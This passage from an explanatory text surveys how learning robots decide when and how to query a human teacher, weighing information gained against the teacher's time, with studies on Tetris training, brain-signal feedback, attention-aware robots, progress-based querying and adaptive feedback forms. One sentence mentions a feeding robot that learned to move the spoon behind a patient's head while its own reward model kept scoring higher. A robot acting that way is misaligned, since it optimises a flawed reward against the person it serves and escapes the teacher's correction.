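| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed less than half as many answers as picking, but slightly more time.

### Benefit against cost

Let $\mathrm{VOI}(q)$ be the expected gain from the answer to query $q$ each time the learner uses it, and $E$ the number of times it will do so. Let $t(q)$ be the seconds the teacher spends on the query, including any interruption, and $w$ the value of one second of her time. The query is worth asking if

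$$E \cdot \mathrm{VOI}(q) \;>\; w \cdot t(q).$$

For the delivery robot, a rating of the towpath was worth about 0.04 per trip. Suppose the teacher needs 17 seconds to watch a simulated trip and rate it, and a second of her time is worth 0.01. If she is already at the screen, the query costs 0.17, which the robot recovers after five trips. If she also loses a minute by leaving other work, the query costs 0.77 and takes 20 trips to recover. The robot can reduce this cost by saving up queries. With five queries per visit, the lost minute adds 12 seconds to each.

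Someone has to choose $w$, and it's hard to say how much better a delivery route must be to justify a second of a person's attention. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking queries by expected information per second:

$$R(q) = \frac{I(q)}{\mathbb{E}[t(q)]}.$$

Ranking queries by information gained per unit of the teacher's time works well when the teacher has a fixed amount of time, such as half an hour. The learner can't use this rate to decide when to stop, because it is positive even for a nearly useless query. The rate also counts information that would never change what the learner does.

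### Hard judgements that teach little

The teacher's rating of a clip with high aleatoric uncertainty provides little information about her goal, and she will probably have to think harder and longer to give it. Suppose half the learner's reward models give "good" a probability of 0.05 for one clip and the other half give it 0.95, and the teacher can judge the clip in 17 seconds. For another clip, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, and she takes 25 seconds. The first clip then provides about 35 times as much information per second of her time.

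Martín-Urcelay and colleagues choose words by expected information gain, partly to avoid asking about neutral words such as "table". Their learner is unsure how people would label these words, mostly because people don't label them consistently.

A teacher with no opinion may give an arbitrary rating just to move on. One study suggests that such ratings can do real damage.

### Showing the teacher what the learner doesn't know

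In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), 51 people trained TAMER to play Tetris over the internet, as often as they liked for a week. Some saw only the game, while others also saw a bar chart of either the learner's uncertainty or the number of lines it had cleared in each game.

The uncertainty bar measured how far the current board was from the three most similar boards the person had already rated:

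$$U = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.3\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3,$$

where $d_1$ is the distance to the nearest. Any rating would shorten the bar for similar boards, whether or not it was a good one. The table gives training time and ratings relative to the group with no chart.

| Chart | People | Training time | Ratings given | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1 | 1 | 927 |
| Learner's uncertainty | 19 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 645 |
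| Learner's performance | 16 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1,242 |

Both charts kept people training longer. The uncertainty chart drew almost four times as many ratings, yet the learners trained with it played worse than those trained without a chart. The differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant, so the charts' effect on performance is much less certain than their effect on effort.

Li and colleagues suspected that people had started rating moves they had no opinion about, just to shrink the bar. To test this, they took the ratings from the group with no chart, added random ratings to some of the unrated moves, and retrained the learners. When 25% of the unrated moves got random ratings, the learners had about the same final performance and average uncertainty as those in the uncertainty group. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. People who scored higher on an empathy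 questionnaire also trained worse learners when they saw the uncertainty chart, perhaps because they felt sorry for the learner, but this was one of 24 correlations tested and could be chance.

The learner can still use its uncertainty to choose queries. It just seems unwise to make reducing that uncertainty the teacher's visible target.

### Slowing down at uncertain actions

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, tried to eliminate the effort of rating. A person watched a simulated robot arm reach around an obstacle while wearing a cap that recorded electrical activity in the brain. Seeing a mistake produces a characteristic brain signal, which a program used to classify each action as good or bad. The program was right only about 55–73% of the time for most people.

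The person still had to watch, so the arm sped through actions it was confident about and slowed down for the rest. For each action, a neural network estimated the evidence that it was good, $e_g$, and the evidence that it was bad, $e_b$. Its confidence was

$$c = \frac{e_g + e_b}{e_g + e_b + 2},$$

and the arm asked for a rating only if $c$ was below a threshold of about 0.4 or 0.5. If we think of evidence as a count of similar ratings, two are enough to reach 0.5. Five good and five bad ratings give 0.83, so the arm wouldn't ask again about an action that keeps getting mixed answers. That saves effort on borderline actions, but an even split can also be bad luck. If each reading is right 60% of the time, ten readings of a clearly good action will split evenly about 20% of the time.

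In tests with simulated readings, Wang and colleagues compared this learner with one that asked about every action and used the same number of ratings. Without selective queries, the policy learned from the ratings performed 55% worse when readings were 60% accurate and 43% worse when they were 70% accurate. The arm returned to its starting position after every collision, so the learner that always asked kept using ratings on the approach to the obstacle, which it had already learned.

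Six people then each did 20 one-minute sessions to calibrate the program and 30 more to train the arm. For four of them, the resulting policy was good enough to guide a second stage of training, in which the arm learned from a reward for reaching the target. For the other two, the program was right only about 51% of the time, and training failed. Nobody trained an arm using queries about every action, so the human test doesn't show how much the selective queries helped. The method also relies on a simulation, because a physical arm can't speed through the familiar parts as easily.

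### Calling back a busy teacher

Slowing down doesn't help if the teacher is in another room. In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) designed a robot that decides when to call the teacher. They cite earlier findings that frequent interruptions make people worse at complex tasks.

The robot learns from an ordinary reward as well as from good-or-bad ratings. For each action $a$ in state $s$, it keeps a score $\Delta(s,a)$, the number of good ratings minus the number of bad ones. It calls the teacher if at least $t$ actions have passed since its last request and

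$$\max_a \Delta(s,a) < 1,$$

which means that it knows no action in this state with more good ratings than bad. Once she arrives, it is equally likely to choose among actions she has never seen and actions she has approved. While she is away, it sticks to approved actions where it can. Most of its experiments therefore happen while someone is there to judge them.

In simulation, the robot sorted four cups into two boxes by colour, with a program as the teacher. Over 100 rounds of the task, it asked for attention about 19 times on average, while a version that asked at every third action asked 185 times. The robot also collected 11% more reward than that version. It asked so much less often because it never asks again in a state where it has an approved action.

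Twelve people then taught a physical robot the same task while copying out long words by hand at another table. Each person did three rounds, and in each round the robot performed twelve actions that took about a minute each.

| Who decided when the person should watch | Actions rated | Words copied |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 5.8 | 77 |
| The robot, at every third action | 4.0 | 120 |
| The robot, with Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping | 3.0 | 136 |

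People copied 77.5% more words with the new method than when they managed their own time. But the fixed timetable, which doesn't depend on what the robot has learned, produced nearly three quarters of that gain. People found all three versions only mildly annoying, with no significant difference between them. The robots also learned about equally well, though twelve actions were too few to reveal much.

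The rule has a weakness that this task would not expose. If the teacher rated the street good even once, even by mistake, the delivery robot would never ask her about the park.

Asking the teacher for ratings at fixed times can also miss the moments that matter. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had 44 people sort crates beside a robot in virtual reality and rate whether it kept its distance. Some were prompted after every third crate, while others opened the rating screen whenever they wanted. The prompted group gave 9.2 ratings per person, compared with 5.2 in the other group, with no clear increase in mental workload. But 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78% of the unprompted ones, and the prompted ratings were a weaker indicator of how safe people later reported feeling.

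Each prompt came just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. Relying on volunteers is also risky, since Coroiu and colleagues had to exclude four more people who gave no ratings. No robot learned from the ratings, so the study doesn't show which set would have trained a better robot.

### Asking when progress stalls

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) presents SPARQ, a rule that uses the learner's progress to decide when it needs help. The learner queries the teacher if its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It must also have some of its query budget left and wait a while after each query. Every query subtracts a fixed amount from the learner's reward.

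Muraleedharan and Anamika J H tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. A program played the teacher and supplied the right action instead of a rating. The arm succeeded 61% of the time without help and every time with SPARQ, which used 13.2% of its budget, about half as much as asking at every step. But asking at random times also always worked, used 12.6% of the budget, and gave a slightly higher return after query costs. The researchers say the task was so simple that help was useful at almost any time. They expect SPARQ to do better on harder tasks, but they tested only this one.

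The arm could measure its progress because it had a reward for grasping the cube and data on how far away the cube was. A learner that has only a reward model might make steady progress towards the wrong goal. The feeding robot that learned to move the spoon behind the patient's head kept scoring higher on its own reward model, so a rule like SPARQ would not have queried the teacher.

### Choosing where to ask and in what form

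Sometimes a different kind of question would demand less of the teacher or reveal more. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies a robot that knows its task but not which side effects people mind, such as breaking a vase on the way to a door. The robot can ask for several kinds of feedback, including approval of an action, a choice between two actions, a correction and a demonstration.

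The robot first groups states with similar features, for example those with a vase on carpet and those with a vase on a hard floor. After each round of answers, it sends more queries to the groups where the answers differed most from its earlier predictions. It then picks one form of feedback $f$ for the whole next batch by maximising

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f}},$$

leaving out a small constant. $\psi(f)$ is the probability that the teacher will answer in that form, and $C(f)$ is what an answer costs her. $V_f$ measures how much the robot's predictions still differ from the answers after it has learned from them, so a form that costs twice as much must leave half the mismatch to score equally well on the first term. The second term favours forms the robot has rarely used, where $t$ is the number of rounds and $n_f$ the number of answers received in that form.

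In four simulated tasks, the robot caused about as little damage as the best alternative, or less. The alternatives included always choosing the form of feedback that took the teacher the least effort, always choosing the one most likely to get an answer, and picking states at random. Avoiding damage made the robot's journeys longer. In a city task where it tried to stay off the grass, its average trip length was 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51 for one that knew all of them in advance.

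When Anand and Saisubramanian tested each form of feedback separately, corrections worked with few queries, though they require a person to watch constantly. Approval needed many more queries. Demonstrations were more useful before corrections in one task and after them in another. But no people took part in these tests. The robot knew beforehand how much each form of feedback would burden the teacher and how likely she was to answer, and every answer was immediate and correct. A real teacher's willingness to answer would depend on how busy she was and how many questions she had already been asked.

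### How teachers react to questions

Cakmak and Thomaz also asked their 18 teachers to rank the robot's questions. Ten found it easiest to say whether a movement was right, though the differences in ease were not statistically significant. Thirteen thought the smartest questions were about a general feature of the task, such as whether to hold the bottle at a certain angle. Each kind of question came with only one task, so the task may have influenced the rankings.

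In a separate experiment, 12 people learned similar tasks and could ask any question. About 82% of their questions were about features, and only 14% asked whether an action was right. Some of the questions about actions covered a single step rather than the whole task. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest having robots ask about single steps too, because a rating of "bad" for a whole movement doesn't show which part was wrong. ARC solves that problem by letting the teacher divide a path into good and bad segments.

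A robot that asks good questions can still ask too many. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach a robot to recognise simple pictures, such as a house, made from two paper shapes. The people labelled examples instead of rating behaviour. In one session the robot asked no questions. In the others it asked after every example, only when it judged a question useful, or only when the person invited a question.

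Only six people taught the robot a picture exactly when it asked no questions. It learned more accurately in all three sessions with questions, and people found it more intelligent and more enjoyable to teach. But the session without questions always came first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Some people disliked the constant questions and felt they had lost control of the lesson. When they had to choose between the two versions that asked fewer questions, two thirds preferred to invite the questions themselves.

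People were free to ignore a question, and they often noticed when the robot could already answer it. When the robot chose when to ask, most of the questions they ignored were ones it could already answer. A learner that asks unnecessary questions may therefore waste the teacher's time and lose her cooperation.

The questions didn't shorten the lessons. People underestimated how much the robot had learned and kept teaching after it had learned what they were teaching. Cakmak and colleagues think lessons could be shorter if the robot showed more clearly what it had learned and when the teacher could stop.
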